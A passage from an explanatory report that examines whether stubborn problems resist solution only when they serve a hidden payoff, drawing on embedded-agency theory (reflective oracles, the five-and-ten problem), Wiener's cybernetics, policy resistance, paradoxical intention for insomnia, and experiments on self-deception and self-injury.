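They think it unlikely that this extends to environments with an element of chance, though the question is open. The learning may also be slow. Bauwens and Kuznetsov (2026), in *Solomonoff induction of selected bits and online classification*, compare two bounds on the predictor's errors. If a program of *k* bits generates the entire sequence, the errors add up to at most about 0.69*k* plus a constant, so each extra bit adds about 0.69 to the bound. If the program fixes only some of the digits, the bound on the squared errors grows exponentially with the program's length. Bauwens and Kuznetsov reduce this exponential bound to a polynomial one for classification rules that run within a set time limit.

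Wyeth and Hutter have shown that, in an environment with no tricks, joint AIXI loses a guarantee that AIXI had. This doesn't establish that joint AIXI would fail in use, because it would choose its own actions and might never choose a sequence that ruins its predictions. Wyeth and Hutter say they don't know whether it would learn to behave well in reasonable environments.

### Oracles that can answer questions about themselves

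Wyeth and Hutter prefer a different repair, which starts from an older obstacle. Suppose a program could predict every program, including those that consult it. Someone could then write a program that consults the predictor about its own output and prints 0 if the predictor says 1 is more likely than not, and 1 otherwise, so the prediction would be wrong either way. As Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025) explain in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, arguments of this kind normally show that an algorithm cannot predict its own behaviour.

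Computer scientists study such limits with oracles, which are imaginary books of answers to questions that ordinary machines can't settle. Usually this produces a hierarchy, in which each book has answers about the machines below it but not about the machines that use it. A *reflective oracle* does have answers about the machines that use it, and it avoids contradiction by answering at random where a definite answer would be wrong. If it answers the contrary program's question with a fair coin toss, the program prints a 1 exactly half the time. Its chance is then neither above nor below 50%, so neither answer is false. Perdomo's forecaster used a coin in a similar way to deal with people who reacted against her forecasts.

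With a reflective oracle, AIXI becomes the same kind of thing as the environments it considers. Its own hypotheses can describe the process that produces its actions, so there is no longer any reason to treat those actions as an adversary's. According to *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* (2026), the reflective version of the predictor learns the selected digits even when the rule behind them involves chance. Whether the ordinary predictor can do this is still an open question.

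The construction also settles an old question in game theory, which economists call the grain of truth problem. Suppose two people play Matching Pennies, in which one wins if their coins match and the other wins if they differ. Each wants to learn the opponent's strategy from experience, so each needs a list of possible strategies that includes the one the opponent is using. But the opponent's strategy is a best response to the opponent's own list, which has to include the first player's strategy, and so on without end. Kalai and Lehrer posed the problem in 1993, and most of the results that followed were proofs that particular solutions were impossible. Wyeth and colleagues build a class of strategies that includes every computable strategy and the best responses to beliefs about the class itself. In a repeated game with known rules, players who learn within this class end up close to an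 equilibrium, where neither could gain more than a little by switching strategies.

A reflective oracle is *limit-computable*, which means a program can print a series of guesses that approach the right answer. Nobody could run the oracle exactly, though, and you never find out how close the current guess is. Limit-computability is still a stronger result than anyone has proved for AIXI itself, and it is the main reason Wyeth and Hutter think the approach is underrated.

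They also regard the agent's unlimited computing power as a serious limitation, because it isn't clear how an agent with no use for a faster processor would reason about improving itself. Demski and Garrabrant add that such an agent knows every consequence of its beliefs. Emmy, their agent inside the world, has neither advantage. Reflective oracles deal with the paradoxes of self-reference, but the agent that uses them is still far too big to fit inside its world.

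### Too small for its world

*The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* begins with the agent's size and uses Conway's Game of Life as its example of a world. The Game of Life is an infinite grid of black and white cells in which each cell's next colour depends on its own colour and those of its eight neighbours. The grid can run any computer program, so a patch of cells can be an agent and the remaining cells its environment. A larger patch has more capacity, but its capacity is always limited because it is a finite part of an infinite grid.

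The paper also addresses what a finite agent should do with its capacity. It defines *interactivity* as the complexity of the agent's future behaviour minus the complexity of that behaviour given the agent's past. An agent scores well by behaving in complex ways that its experience lets it predict. The paper proves that an agent pursuing interactivity does worse if it ever stops learning.

In one experiment, an agent observed only its own actions, so it fully controlled what it experienced. It still couldn't finish learning, because every change in its behaviour gave it something new to predict. Agents built from deep linear networks stayed interactive, producing actions that looked like a slowly changing wave, and they did better as the networks grew. Agents built from the more common nonlinear networks collapsed and produced nothing predictable. The experiment's goal rewarded agents for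 changing what they had to predict, so the result is little evidence about agents with other goals, such as finding food.

An agent's small size makes a problem hard, but doesn't make it resist being solved. An agent that tries to model itself faces both difficulties. A woman who tries to write down everything she does today must also write down that she is writing, and every entry creates another thing to record. She can avoid this with a summary, such as "spent the afternoon on this diary". A full self-description can be possible, since the agent in the five-and-ten problem has a complete copy of its own program. Working out everything that follows from the description is harder, because an agent that simulates itself step by step must also simulate its own simulating.

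### Predicting agents like oneself

Other agents make the regress worse, since my prediction of you has to allow for your prediction of me. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* starts as joint AIXI does, by having each agent predict its own actions along with its percepts. It uses reflective oracles to ensure that the true universe, including the agent, is among the hypotheses, but these oracles require unlimited computing.

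An agent that predicts itself and others together can notice that it resembles them. They may be alike because they have a common origin, like two copies of one AI model or two animals with shared genes, or because they came to the same solution separately. The agent needs no special rule to notice this, because its starting weights favour universes with short descriptions. A universe with two similar agents has a shorter description than one with two dissimilar agents, since much of the description of one agent can be reused for the other.

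Similarity between agents changes what it makes sense for them to do. In the twin prisoner's dilemma, two copies of an agent each choose whether to cooperate or defect. Each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and leaves the other with 0. Under causal decision theory, an agent judges an action only by what it brings about. Its choice can't affect its twin's, and defecting earns more whatever the twin does, so it should defect. Under evidential decision theory, an agent chooses the action that would be the best news about how things will turn out. If its twin makes the same choice with probability *q*, it can expect 3*q* points when it cooperates and 5 − 4*q* when it defects, so cooperating is better news when *q* is above 5/7, or about 71%. Exact copies are well above that, so they cooperate and get 3 points each instead of 1.

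In the twin case, an agent that sees itself as part of the world can solve a problem that an agent that sees itself as separate can't. It does so by treating its own action as information about its situation, which is also what caused the trouble at the bridge. The information is real in the twin case, but at the bridge it came from a circular proof, and nobody has a general way for the agent itself to tell the difference.

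*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* proves that its agents approach a state in which each is doing nearly the best it can according to its own beliefs. The definition of this state allows those beliefs to be wrong about actions that no agent takes, because nothing happens to correct them. An agent that always takes the five is in much the same position.

### Resistance without a payoff

In *Irrationality is Socially Strategic*, Valentine infers that any problem that resists being solved must have a local incentive behind it. The five-and-ten problem is a counterexample. It is embedded because the agent's own reasoning is part of what it reasons about, and it resists being solved because a longer search, which ought to correct the agent's mistake, produces it instead. But taking the five solves no other problem and benefits nobody, and it leaves the agent with five dollars less than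 it could have had.

The other cases are weaker. Joint AIXI may never run into the difficulty that Wyeth and Hutter found, and an agent too small for its world mostly has an ordinary hard problem. So the argument against the incentive rests on a few logical puzzles. These puzzles don't refute the whole conjecture, since each depends on the agent being inside its own problem. Embedding can apparently produce resistance even when nothing needs protecting.

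Valentine might class the lost five dollars with optical illusions, but people can learn to correct for an illusion, whereas this agent would find nothing to correct however often it checked its proof. A better defence is that Valentine was writing about evolved creatures, mainly people, and people take the ten dollars. The puzzles prove that a problem can resist being solved even when nothing has an incentive to keep it unsolved, but they don't show how often this happens.

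Something like the cosmic-ray argument seems possible for a person. A woman who has never asked for a raise might think that she would ask only if she were desperate, and that desperate people ask badly. So she expects it to go badly and doesn't ask. When she thinks it over, she repeats the same argument, and because she never asks, she never sees it go well. Valentine would look for a hidden benefit in not asking, and there may be one, such as never having to hear her boss say no. But the argument could keep her from asking even if there were none.

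## Telling embedding apart from other causes of resistance

The woman who never asks for a raise and the agent that takes the five dollars are both inside their problems. A problem that resisted a solver entirely outside it would count more strongly against Valentine's general claim. Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), drew a distinction that helps in looking for such a problem.

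### Two kinds of devil

Wiener (1950), in *The Human Use of Human Beings*, describes the scientist as playing a game against a devil, which is disorder, and asks whether this devil is Manichaean or Augustinian. The Manichaeans, a religious movement of late antiquity, believed that evil was a power in its own right, while Augustine came to think it was only the absence of good. Wiener's Manichaean devil is determined to win. He bluffs, keeps his policy secret, and changes it if we show signs of working it out. The Augustinian devil is a measure of our own weakness. We may need all our resources to discover his policy, but he doesn't change it once we have.

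Wiener thinks nature is Augustinian, and quotes Einstein, "The Lord is subtle, but he isn't simply mean." A physicist may need decades to understand how something works, but it won't start working differently because she is getting close. Her success depends on her best moments, because one good day can leave a result that later bad days can't undo. A chess player's success depends more on avoiding bad moments, because an alert opponent will use any mistake. Wiener offers his own experience as evidence, since he could do useful work in science but kept spoiling his chess through carelessness at critical moments.

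Valentine describes objective problems in almost the same terms, as possibly hard but straightforward. That description fits the physicist, but the chess player is harder to classify because it isn't obvious that she is inside her problem.

### Opponents on the far side of the boundary

Winning is a Cartesian problem for the chess player when her opponent is a program that uses only the board position and has no record of her earlier games, because her beliefs then matter only through her moves. The problem still resists being solved, since the program can counter those moves. When she attacks a knight, for example, the program moves it to a square where it threatens her queen.

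Bacteria can do the same without any strategy. Imagine an infection of a billion bacteria, of which one in ten million can survive a certain drug. The doctor gives the drug and kills all but 100. If nothing else stops those 100, then after about 23 doublings the infection is nearly as large as before, and the drug no longer works on it. The treatment made the infection resistant by killing the susceptible bacteria, and the doctor's opinion of the bacteria had no effect.

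Bacteria fall between Wiener's two devils, because they don't bluff, but a treatment that works on them can later stop working. Another passage in the book offers a better explanation of them. Discussing Darwin and the cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby, Wiener remarks that a system nobody designed for a purpose can look purposeful, because the arrangements we end up seeing are the ones that last. A resistant infection looks like a counter-attack because the bacteria we see are the ones that survived the drug.

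In poker, by contrast, a player bluffs partly to win the hand and partly so that the others can never be certain he isn't bluffing, an explanation Wiener credits to John von Neumann. A poker opponent therefore tries to influence what the solver believes and responds to what he can tell of her beliefs, which is one of the four routes that make a problem embedded. A solver with an opponent has to know whether he responds only to her acts or also to her thinking before she can tell whether she is inside the problem.

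A defender of Valentine would not find an embedded problem behind the chess program or the bacteria. The program's replies are part of its own solution to the problem of winning, but a program like this one is outside the board, as Alexei is outside his video game. Bacteria can't be embedded through their beliefs about the doctor, because they have none. Valentine's argument also looks for a payoff to the person who has the problem, and the patient gains nothing from the bacteria's survival.

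### Narrowing the claim

Valentine has a better reply in *Irrationality is Socially Strategic*, which also describes protected problems as part of a process that distorts what people take to be real and hides the distortion from them. The chess program opposes the player's moves but doesn't distort her thinking in this way, and she still does best by judging the position honestly. Likewise, the doctor does better the more accurately she knows which drugs the bacteria survive. So perhaps "fights being solved" should mean "distorts the solver's thinking about it".

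Defining resistance as interference with the solver's thinking is probably close to what Valentine cared about from the start, but it makes "only embedded problems resist" nearly true by definition. The rest of the argument, that the distortion benefits the solver and that the benefit is usually social, can still be tested.

Valentine's argument starts from the fact that a problem keeps coming back, which anyone can notice. Under the narrower reading, someone with a recurring problem would first have to establish that their thinking about it is distorted, and Valentine holds that people generally can't see this in themselves.

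Deception is an awkward case even for the narrower claim. Suppose an army sets out inflatable tanks, and an enemy general who sees them in aerial photographs expects the attack in the wrong place. His opponents have given him a false picture of the battle, even though he is looking at it from outside and the people who inflated the tanks may know nothing about him. Wiener thought scientists were especially easy to deceive because they are used to treating nature as an honourable enemy, a habit that helps them in the laboratory but makes them dupes in war and politics.

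Valentine could answer that the general reasons soundly from bad evidence, and that more truth-seeking, such as sending someone to kick a tank, would fix the problem. That seems right, but it means the narrow claim covers only distortions that arise on the solver's own side.

### Systems that push back

A problem can also resist being solved when there is no opponent. One of Wiener's examples is a gun that turns to follow a target. In cold weather the grease stiffens and the gun lags, so engineers fit a device that measures the lag and adds force to correct it. If the device adds too much force, the gun swings past the target, the device pulls it back, and the swings can keep getting wider.

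For example, suppose the gun points 10 degrees short of the target, and the device always moves it by two and a half times the error. The gun moves 25 degrees and ends up 15 degrees too far. The next correction moves it back 37.5 degrees, which leaves it 22.5 degrees short. Each correction makes the error 50% larger. If the device moved the gun by only half the error each time, the error would shrink from 10 degrees to 5, then to 2.5, and so on.

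Each attempt to aim the gun creates the error that the next attempt must correct, and correcting harder makes the error worse. The swinging doesn't depend on anyone's beliefs, and nobody gains from it. This seems the plainest counterexample to the idea that Cartesian problems don't resist being solved. It is also easy to solve once somebody sees the cause, because the engineer only has to reduce the corrective force.

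Jay Forrester, the MIT engineer who founded system dynamics, thought governments often behaved like that device. System dynamics is a way of modelling companies and cities on a computer as networks of feedback. *Counterintuitive Behavior of Social Systems* (Forrester, 1971) discusses American government programmes that had no effect or did harm. In recollections quoted in *How the Urban Decay Crisis Was Solved*, Forrester says his model of a city suggested that all the major urban policies of the time ranged from neutral to highly detrimental, and that building low-cost housing was the most damaging. In the model, the new housing took up land that employers could have used and drew in more people who needed work, so more people competed for fewer jobs.

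Those results came from a model, which contains only the feedback its author put there. Forrester recalled an MIT professor of social science telling him that he didn't care whether Forrester was right or wrong. That reaction looks much more like what Valentine describes, a piece of thinking that resists correction, perhaps because a social scientist who agreed would have had to explain himself to his colleagues. But the professor's reaction and the housing shortage are separate problems, because the city in the model would resist change just as strongly if everyone at MIT had agreed with Forrester.

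Births in Romania provide a measured example of resistance. The government banned most abortions in 1966 because it wanted a larger population. The birth rate rose from about 14 per 1,000 people that year to about 27 in 1967, but by 1983 it had fallen back to about 14, with the ban still in force. The systems scientist Donella Meadows used Romania as an example of what she called policy resistance, in which several parties pull the same quantity towards different goals and each pulls harder when another gains. In simularch's account of the case in *Foundation 18*, surveillance became more intrusive, the networks that evaded it became more sophisticated, and more mothers died as women turned to more dangerous methods. simularch also writes that the birth rate barely moved, which fits the end of the period but leaves out the first year, when the policy appeared to be a great success.

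The government was outside this problem in the relevant sense, because women responded to its laws and its police, not to its private opinions. It would have been inside if they had responded to what they expected it to do next, as motorists do when they hear a rumour of a petrol tax and fill up the night before. Valentine's second step is partly right, because the low birth rate was part of a solution. But the solution belonged to Romanian families, who knew why they wanted it. Valentine's argument assumes that the person who has the problem is also the person who protects it, but in politics these are usually different people.

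John Sterman, who continued Forrester's line of work at MIT, argues that "side effects" are simply effects that people left out of their model. On this view, the cure for policy resistance is a better model of the system, so truth-seeking is still the right approach even though the problem resists being solved.

### Wicked problems

People often call such problems "wicked", a term made famous in 1973 by the design theorist Horst Rittel and the city planner Melvin Webber. They were writing about public planning, such as deciding where a motorway should go or how to reduce street crime, and listed ten properties that distinguish these problems from the "tame" ones of science and engineering. People can't agree on a definitive statement of a wicked problem, and there is no clear point at which it is solved. Each attempt to solve it has consequences that can't be undone, so planners can't practise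 first. Each wicked problem can also be seen as a symptom of another.

Rittel and Webber meant by the last property that crime might be a symptom of poverty, and poverty of something further back. This resembles Valentine's idea that a stubborn problem is part of something else, but being a symptom of poverty doesn't make crime part of anyone's solution. Rittel and Webber also specified that "wicked" didn't mean social systems had malicious intent.

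A problem can fit everything on their list without resisting attempts to solve it. A council choosing a motorway route can face a fully wicked problem, with residents who disagree about what the road is for and no way to build it twice, and the road may still be built as planned. When a wicked problem does resist, the cause is something else, such as opponents or feedback. Calling a problem wicked therefore means that it is hard to define and to judge, but doesn't explain why attempts to solve it fail.

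### When trying is the obstacle

With opponents and feedback, the resistance comes from outside the solver. In the opposite case, little outside the solver matters, and the effort to solve the problem keeps it going. According to Espie's *Paradoxical Intention Therapy*, people blush when they try not to, stammer when they try to prevent it, and stay awake when they try to sleep.

The best-known demonstration is an experiment that the psychologist Daniel Wegner and his colleagues published in 1987. They asked students to spend five minutes saying aloud whatever came to mind while trying not to think of a white bear, and to ring a bell each time they thought of one. The students kept ringing the bell, and when they were then told to think about white bears, they did so more than students who had been allowed to from the start. Wegner proposed that part of the mind has to keep checking for the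 forbidden thought, and that checking for it requires keeping it in mind.

Later meta-analyses, which pool the results of many experiments, support part of this. The rebound after people stop suppressing a thought is fairly reliable. But suppression makes a thought more frequent during the suppression itself mainly when people are also doing something else demanding. Without a second task, they can keep the thought away for a while.

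Sleep is a better test, because people with insomnia badly want to solve the problem and researchers have tested a treatment based on this explanation. *Paradoxical intention as a treatment for insomnia disorder* (Salim, Jansson-Fröjmark and colleagues, 2024) describes two accounts of how effort might keep people awake. In the older one, a person thinks she can fall asleep at will, tries hard, gets frustrated when it doesn't work, and so becomes more alert. In the later one, she pays attention to signs of trouble, such as her heartbeat or a noise outside, and forms a conscious intention to fall asleep. The intention interrupts the normal winding down. She then tries harder, or goes to bed earlier to allow more time for sleep, which gives her longer to lie awake.

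When clinicians ask good sleepers what they do to fall asleep, the sleepers typically say they do nothing (Ong, Lazar and Broomfield, 2025, *Feasibility and Preliminary Efficacy of Online-Delivered Paradoxical Intention Therapy*).

The treatment is called paradoxical intention, and therapists adapted it in the 1970s from the work of the psychiatrist Viktor Frankl. The patient goes to bed, turns out the light and gently tries to stay awake. If the effort to sleep was keeping the patient awake, giving it up should let them fall asleep.

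Paradoxical intention does seem to help with insomnia. *Paradoxical intention for insomnia* (2021), a meta-analysis of ten trials, found large improvements in the main symptoms compared with no treatment, and smaller but often still moderate ones compared with other treatments. According to Salim and colleagues, people improved most in how difficult they found it to fall asleep and least in how long they took. Compared with other treatments, the effect on the time taken was negligible. An older review, *Diagnosis and treatment of chronic insomnia*, gives a moderate effect on that time, of 0.63 to 0.73 standard deviations. Both figures are uncertain because the trials are few and mostly decades old.

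In one of two small recent trials, Ong and colleagues recruited people with insomnia symptoms who also scored high on a questionnaire about sleep effort, and randomly assigned 13 to paradoxical intention and 13 to standard advice on sleep habits. In the paradoxical intention group, sleep effort fell and participants reported sleeping better. But that group had two hour-long sessions and the advice group had only one session, so some of the benefit may have come from the extra attention.

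*Efficacy of a Paradoxical Intervention in the Treatment of Sleep-Onset Insomnia* (2026) had a stronger comparison. It enrolled 26 women aged 40 to 70 who, on average, took 76 minutes to fall asleep and had had insomnia for 17 years. Their scores didn't change during a four-week wait before treatment. Half then spent six weeks learning to try to stay awake, while the rest learned to replace bedtime worries with calming imagery. Both groups improved, and their final scores didn't differ significantly. Among those who finished, 7 of 11 women in the paradoxical group had a clinically significant improvement, compared with 3 of 11 in the imagery group. With groups that small, a gap at least that wide would occur by chance about one time in five. A further analysis that adjusted for menopausal symptoms did favour the paradoxical treatment.

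These trials don't show whether the treatment works for the reason its inventors gave. In three of the trials in the meta-analysis, people's anxiety about sleeping also fell a lot, as the theory predicts. But Salim and colleagues object that nobody tested whether the drop in anxiety caused the better sleep. People who start sleeping better presumably also worry less about it. The calming imagery also casts doubt on the inventors' explanation, because it worked about as well without asking anyone to stay awake, though perhaps it too took people's minds off trying to sleep.

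If the explanation is even roughly right, insomnia is an embedded problem that resists being solved, because the solver's intention to sleep helps keep her awake and the obvious remedy makes the insomnia worse. Yet the explanation doesn't require insomnia to have any benefit. Being alert when something seems wrong is generally useful, but when the thing that seems wrong is being awake, that alertness prevents sleep.

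Unlike an optical illusion, insomnia appears to be a side effect that actively resists attempts to get rid of it. Some people with insomnia may benefit from it, for example because their partner deals with the children in the morning, but it would resist even without such benefits.

Some of Valentine's own examples may work the same way. The clingy partner clings because she is afraid of being left. Being told that clinging drives people away gives her another reason to be afraid, so she clings harder. A hidden social strategy could produce this pattern, but so could fear alone. The man at the bar who worries about his own worry is even more like the person who lies awake worrying about lying awake.

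### Embedded problems that give no trouble

Being inside a problem doesn't always make it hard to solve. Two friends want to have lunch together but haven't said which of two cafés they'll go to. The right one for her is whichever he goes to, which depends on where he expects her to go, which depends on what he thinks she expects of him. The problem is about as deeply embedded as a problem can be, since the answer depends only on the two friends' beliefs about each other. Yet she can solve it by sending him a message that says "the one by the station".

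The message works because both friends want the same thing and neither loses anything once the matter is settled. His response completes her attempt, whereas the chess program would have responded by going to the other café.

Wiener gives an even more ordinary example: picking up a cigar. The muscles involved are part of the smoker, who doesn't know which ones they are, and they may be tired. His nervous system keeps measuring how far his hand still has to go and adjusts the movement. Feedback and embedding occur together here, and he succeeds in picking up the cigar.

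### Five causes and three checks

A problem that keeps coming back could therefore have at least four causes besides plain difficulty. The person trying to solve it may have an opponent, or she may be trying to change a system that counteracts her changes. Her effort may itself be the obstacle, or the problem may be protecting something, as Valentine supposes. Three checks could help her tell which cause applies.

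She could *hide the attempt* by doing the same thing without letting anyone else know. She could *hand the problem to an outsider*, someone equally able who has no part in it, to try the same remedy. Or she could *remove the payoff* by finding out what she gains from having the problem, then getting it some other way or doing without it.

| Cause | Hide the attempt | Hand it to an outsider | Remove the payoff |
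|---|---|---|---|
| Opponent | Resistance weakens if the opponent relied on knowing her plans; bacteria carry on as before | The outsider meets the same resistance | No change |
| Feedback | No change, since the system responds to effects | The outsider meets the same resistance | No change |
| Self-defeating effort | No change, unless being watched was what made her try so hard | Resistance stops, if it is something another person can do for her | No change |
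| Protecting payoff | Resistance weakens if the payoff depends on other people knowing | The outsider finds an answer, and she doesn't use it or undoes it | Resistance weakens or stops |
| Plain difficulty | No change | As hard as before, but progress stays made | No change |

The predictions in the table are this report's own inferences from the cases above. Nobody has tested them as a set, and several could fail.

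The outsider column comes nearest to a test for embedding. If a problem resists a new solver in the same way, the resistance probably didn't depend on the old one. For example, the gun will swing just as widely for a new engineer if she leaves the push unchanged. But many embedded problems, such as falling asleep, can't be handed to someone else. An outsider also may not remain one, as when a friend who offers to settle a couple's quarrel soon has a history with both of them.

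Hiding the attempt is the easiest check to misread. If a woman's diet starts to work once she stops telling her family about it, their concern may have been the benefit she got from failing. Her brother may instead have been an opponent who kept bringing round cakes, or being watched may have made her try too hard. The check narrows down the explanations, but she would need another one to decide between these three.

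Removing the payoff is the test that best distinguishes Valentine's explanation from the others, because it should make no difference if the resistance has another cause. It is also the hardest test to carry out. On Valentine's account, the person with the problem doesn't know what the payoff is, so if nothing changes, she may have removed the wrong one. Removing the payoff can also leave the original problem in place. If Freud's workman lost his income from begging, he would have no further reason to avoid the surgeon but would still need surgery.

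A commenter under Valentine's post describes a case that the checks might have sorted out. A friend he knew from the internet was afraid of needles, and his attempts to cure her from a distance had little effect. Later she came to stay for a week. They did scarier things for fun, and the fear went away without their ever returning to it. He thinks she learned to trust somebody else more than her own fears, which would make the cause social. But everyone also stopped trying to cure her that week. If she had spent a week doing frightening things for fun on her own, with nobody to trust or impress, the result might have shown whether the fear went away because of the trust or because the attempts to cure her had stopped.

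## Testing whether a stubborn problem serves a social purpose

People can't remove the payoff from a stubborn problem until they know what the payoff is. In *Irrationality is Socially Strategic*, Valentine advises them to assume that they are secretly being strategic, and to ask what social advantage the problem might bring them. For example, a woman who is often upset around her boyfriend may realise that he does what she wants more readily when she is having a hard time.

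The advice is a good shortcut only if most protected problems serve a social purpose. Valentine thinks nearly all of them do, based mainly on experience. Better evidence exists, though most of the people who collected it were asking a different question.

### When it pays not to know

Valentine's clearest example is a man who is attracted to other men but hates gay people. He lives among people who would condemn the attraction, and he has hidden it even from himself. Some invented numbers illustrate how this could help him.

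- If his neighbours find out, they exclude him, which costs him 10.
- If he knows what he feels, there is a 0.5 chance that they will notice, since he has something to hide and it shows.
- If he doesn't know, the chance is only 0.1.
- Not knowing costs him 3 in bad decisions, such as marrying a woman he doesn't desire.

On average, he loses 0.5 × 10 = 5 if he knows and 0.1 × 10 + 3 = 4 if he doesn't, so he does slightly better by deceiving himself.

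In general, let *E* be the cost of exclusion, *c* the cost of the false belief, and *d*₁ and *d*₀ the chances of detection with and without awareness. Awareness costs *d*₁*E*, and self-deception costs *d*₀*E* + *c*. Self-deception is cheaper when

$$(d_1 - d_0)\,E > c$$

A false belief benefits its holder overall when the fall in the chance of detection, multiplied by the harm of exclusion, is greater than the harm of the belief itself. For this man, the belief reduces the expected harm of exclusion by 0.4 × 10 = 4 and does a harm of 3, so he benefits overall.

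The answer could change in a more tolerant town. If the harm from exclusion were 7.5, the two options would be equal, and below that he would be better off knowing. A man whose face never reveals anything gains nothing from self-deception even in the harshest town, because awareness doesn't raise his chance of detection. The harm from the false belief also tends to grow with age, from what may be a few awkward dates at twenty to what may be a marriage at forty.

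Valentine calls this Newcomblike self-deception, after Newcomb's problem. The neighbours resemble the predictor in that problem because they respond to what they can tell about the man's mind as well as to what he does. He might fare worse if he knew, even if he said and did the same things.

The man can't make this calculation himself, since he would have to know about the attraction to include it. Something else must have fitted his beliefs to his situation, perhaps natural selection acting on his ancestors or his own learning from small rewards and punishments. Rival theories of self-deception differ mostly over which process is responsible.

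### Trivers's theory and its critics

The evolutionary biologist Robert Trivers proposed in his 1976 foreword to Richard Dawkins's *The Selfish Gene* that natural selection can favour self-deception. If animals deceive one another, he reasoned, selection will favour those that can spot deceit. It will then favour deceivers who keep some facts and motives unconscious, because they won't give themselves away.

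Von Hippel and Trivers (2011), in *The evolution and psychology of self-deception*, developed this into a full theory and added two advantages. The self-deceiver avoids the mental effort of conscious deception, and people may punish him less if they discover the deception. Suppose the effort of hiding adds 1 to our man's expected loss, and his neighbours would punish him half as much if they thought he hadn't known. His expected loss is then 5 + 1 = 6 if he knows, and 0.1 × 5 + 3 = 3.5 if he doesn't.

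An old puzzle about self-deception is how one person can be both the deceiver and the deceived. Von Hippel and Trivers answer that the mind isn't unified. A person can have an unconscious memory or attitude that differs from the conscious one, and do things automatically that she wouldn't do deliberately.

The psychologist Steven Pinker, in one of the comments published with the article, *Representations and decision rules in the theory of self-deception* (2011), called the theory powerful but applied too widely. He pointed out that a false belief isn't self-deception unless the person also holds an accurate version somewhere in their mind. He also thought self-deception was useful only when an audience might detect a lie. A person who merely needs courage would do better to keep an honest estimate of the odds and become willing to act on lower ones, much as the man on the dating site did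 when he sent messages he expected to fail.

In *Get thee to a laboratory* (2011), the psychologist David Dunning suggested that people can deceive others without first deceiving themselves, simply by not caring what the truth is. A salesman who has never asked himself whether the car is reliable has no guilty knowledge to give away, and he hasn't had to convince himself of anything. Dunning also wanted experiments. Even sympathetic commentators conceded that the evidence so far was mostly about what happens within one person, with little on whether self-deceivers fool anybody else.

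A further difficulty is that people are bad at detecting lies. In *Accuracy of deception judgments* (2006), Charles Bond and Bella DePaulo pooled studies with nearly 25,000 judges, who told lies from truths correctly 54% of the time, when guessing would have given 50%. The judges labeled 47% of lies and 39% of truths as lies. If a sincere falsehood sounds like a truth, believing it lowers the chance of detection by only 0.08. Our man would gain 0.08 × 10 = 0.8 from a false belief that harms him by 3, so self-deception would benefit him overall only if exclusion harmed him by more than 37.5.

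Von Hippel and Trivers argued that such studies make lying look easier than it is, because the judges are strangers who have little at stake and usually can't ask questions. A neighbour of twenty years has had more practice reading the person's face. This objection seems fair, but it means we can only guess how much detection falls, and the whole calculation depends on that amount.

### Persuading oneself first

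The economists Peter Schwardmann and Joël van der Weele tested the theory directly in *Deception and self-deception* (2019), with 688 people across two experiments. Participants did a demanding mental task. Half then learned that they could earn money by convincing others, in a short face-to-face conversation, that they had done better than their rivals. When participants privately estimated how well they had done, this half was significantly more overconfident than the other.

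Schwardmann and van der Weele also tested whether confidence was an advantage. They gave people partly random feedback, so luck made some of them more confident than their performance warranted. The extra confidence made them more persuasive in the conversations that followed.

This is good evidence for both halves of Trivers's idea, that people inflate their beliefs when they expect to persuade someone and that this makes them more persuasive. But the comparison measures only how much overconfidence that expectation adds. It doesn't explain why people without it can be overconfident too.

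In *Strategically delusional* (2020), Alice Soldà and colleagues paid some participants to judge their own test performance accurately and others to convince a group that they had done well. Those who expected to persuade overestimated themselves more, and when they could choose which feedback to seek, they favored feedback likely to be good news. The evidence that this made them more persuasive was only suggestive. Von Hippel was one of Soldà's co-authors, so the study isn't a wholly independent check on his theory.

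Schwardmann and van der Weele, with Egon Tripodi, then studied the question outside the laboratory. *Self-Persuasion* (2022) reports field experiments at international debating competitions, where the organisers randomly assign debaters to argue for or against a motion. Debaters moved towards their assigned side in their factual beliefs, their attitudes and their confidence that the side was right, even though the researchers paid them for accuracy on the factual questions. The effects were smaller than in laboratory studies, but they persisted after debaters had spent an hour hearing the other side's arguments, and a tenfold increase in the payment for accuracy didn't remove them.

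That last result fits poorly with the sum above, because a higher payment for accuracy makes a false belief more expensive. The economist Bryan Caplan holds that people are less likely to keep a false belief when it does them more harm. *The Tragedy of the Social Epistemology Commons*, a post on LessWrong, quotes his example of an army that believes in rewards for dying in a holy war. The belief does the soldiers little harm until the battle turns, and then they run away. The debaters may not have had enough at stake, since a payment ten times larger was still small.

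The debaters also probably weren't hiding anything. Everyone knew the sides had been assigned at random, so no judge would have held it against a debater if she privately disagreed with her own speech. A more ordinary explanation is that she had spent her preparation time thinking of arguments for one side, and those arguments came to mind when the researchers asked what she believed.

None of these experiments involves a stubborn problem. An overconfident guess about a test is very different from a habit someone has failed to break for twenty years, and no participant was trying to get rid of the bias. The experiments make Valentine's mechanism credible, but they don't show how many protected problems it explains.

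### Changing what follows the behaviour

Some people with severe developmental disabilities hit their heads or bite their hands, sometimes badly enough to do permanent damage. They often can't speak, so they can't explain their motives. In a *functional analysis*, a behaviour analyst changes what happens after the behaviour and records how often it occurs.

Brian Iwata and colleagues, who developed the method, typically compared four arrangements. In one, the therapist ignores the person except to express concern each time he hurts himself. In another, she sets tasks and briefly stops them whenever he hurts himself. In a third, he is alone with nothing to do. The fourth, with toys, regular attention and no demands, is the comparison. If he hits his head mostly when doing so stops the tasks, he is probably doing it to escape them. If he does it just as much alone, other people's responses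 can't be keeping it going.

*The Functions of Self-Injurious Behavior* (Iwata and colleagues, 1994) reports 152 such analyses.

| What kept the self-injury going | Cases | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Escape from tasks or other unpleasant situations | 58 | 38% |
| Attention, food or objects | 40 | 26% |
| The sensation itself, or another effect that needs no other person | 39 | 26% |
| More than one of these | 8 | 5% |
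| No clear pattern | 7 | 5% |

Behaviour analysts class the first two rows, which total 98 cases (64%), as social because another person provides the consequence. Hanley and colleagues in 2003 and Beavers and colleagues in 2013 reviewed published analyses that also covered other behaviour, such as aggression. In those reviews, roughly a sixth of cases did not depend on another person.

A social payoff is therefore a good first guess for this population, but "nearly always" is too strong. The word "social" also makes the evidence look more favorable to Valentine than it is, because Valentine has in mind things like belonging and reputation. Suppose a man hits his head when a nurse tries to brush his teeth, and she stops. The nurse provides the escape, but he wants to be rid of the toothbrush, and he would presumably dislike a machine just as much. Only some of the 40 cases in the second row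 come close to what Valentine means, because a person who injures himself to get food isn't seeking belonging or reputation.

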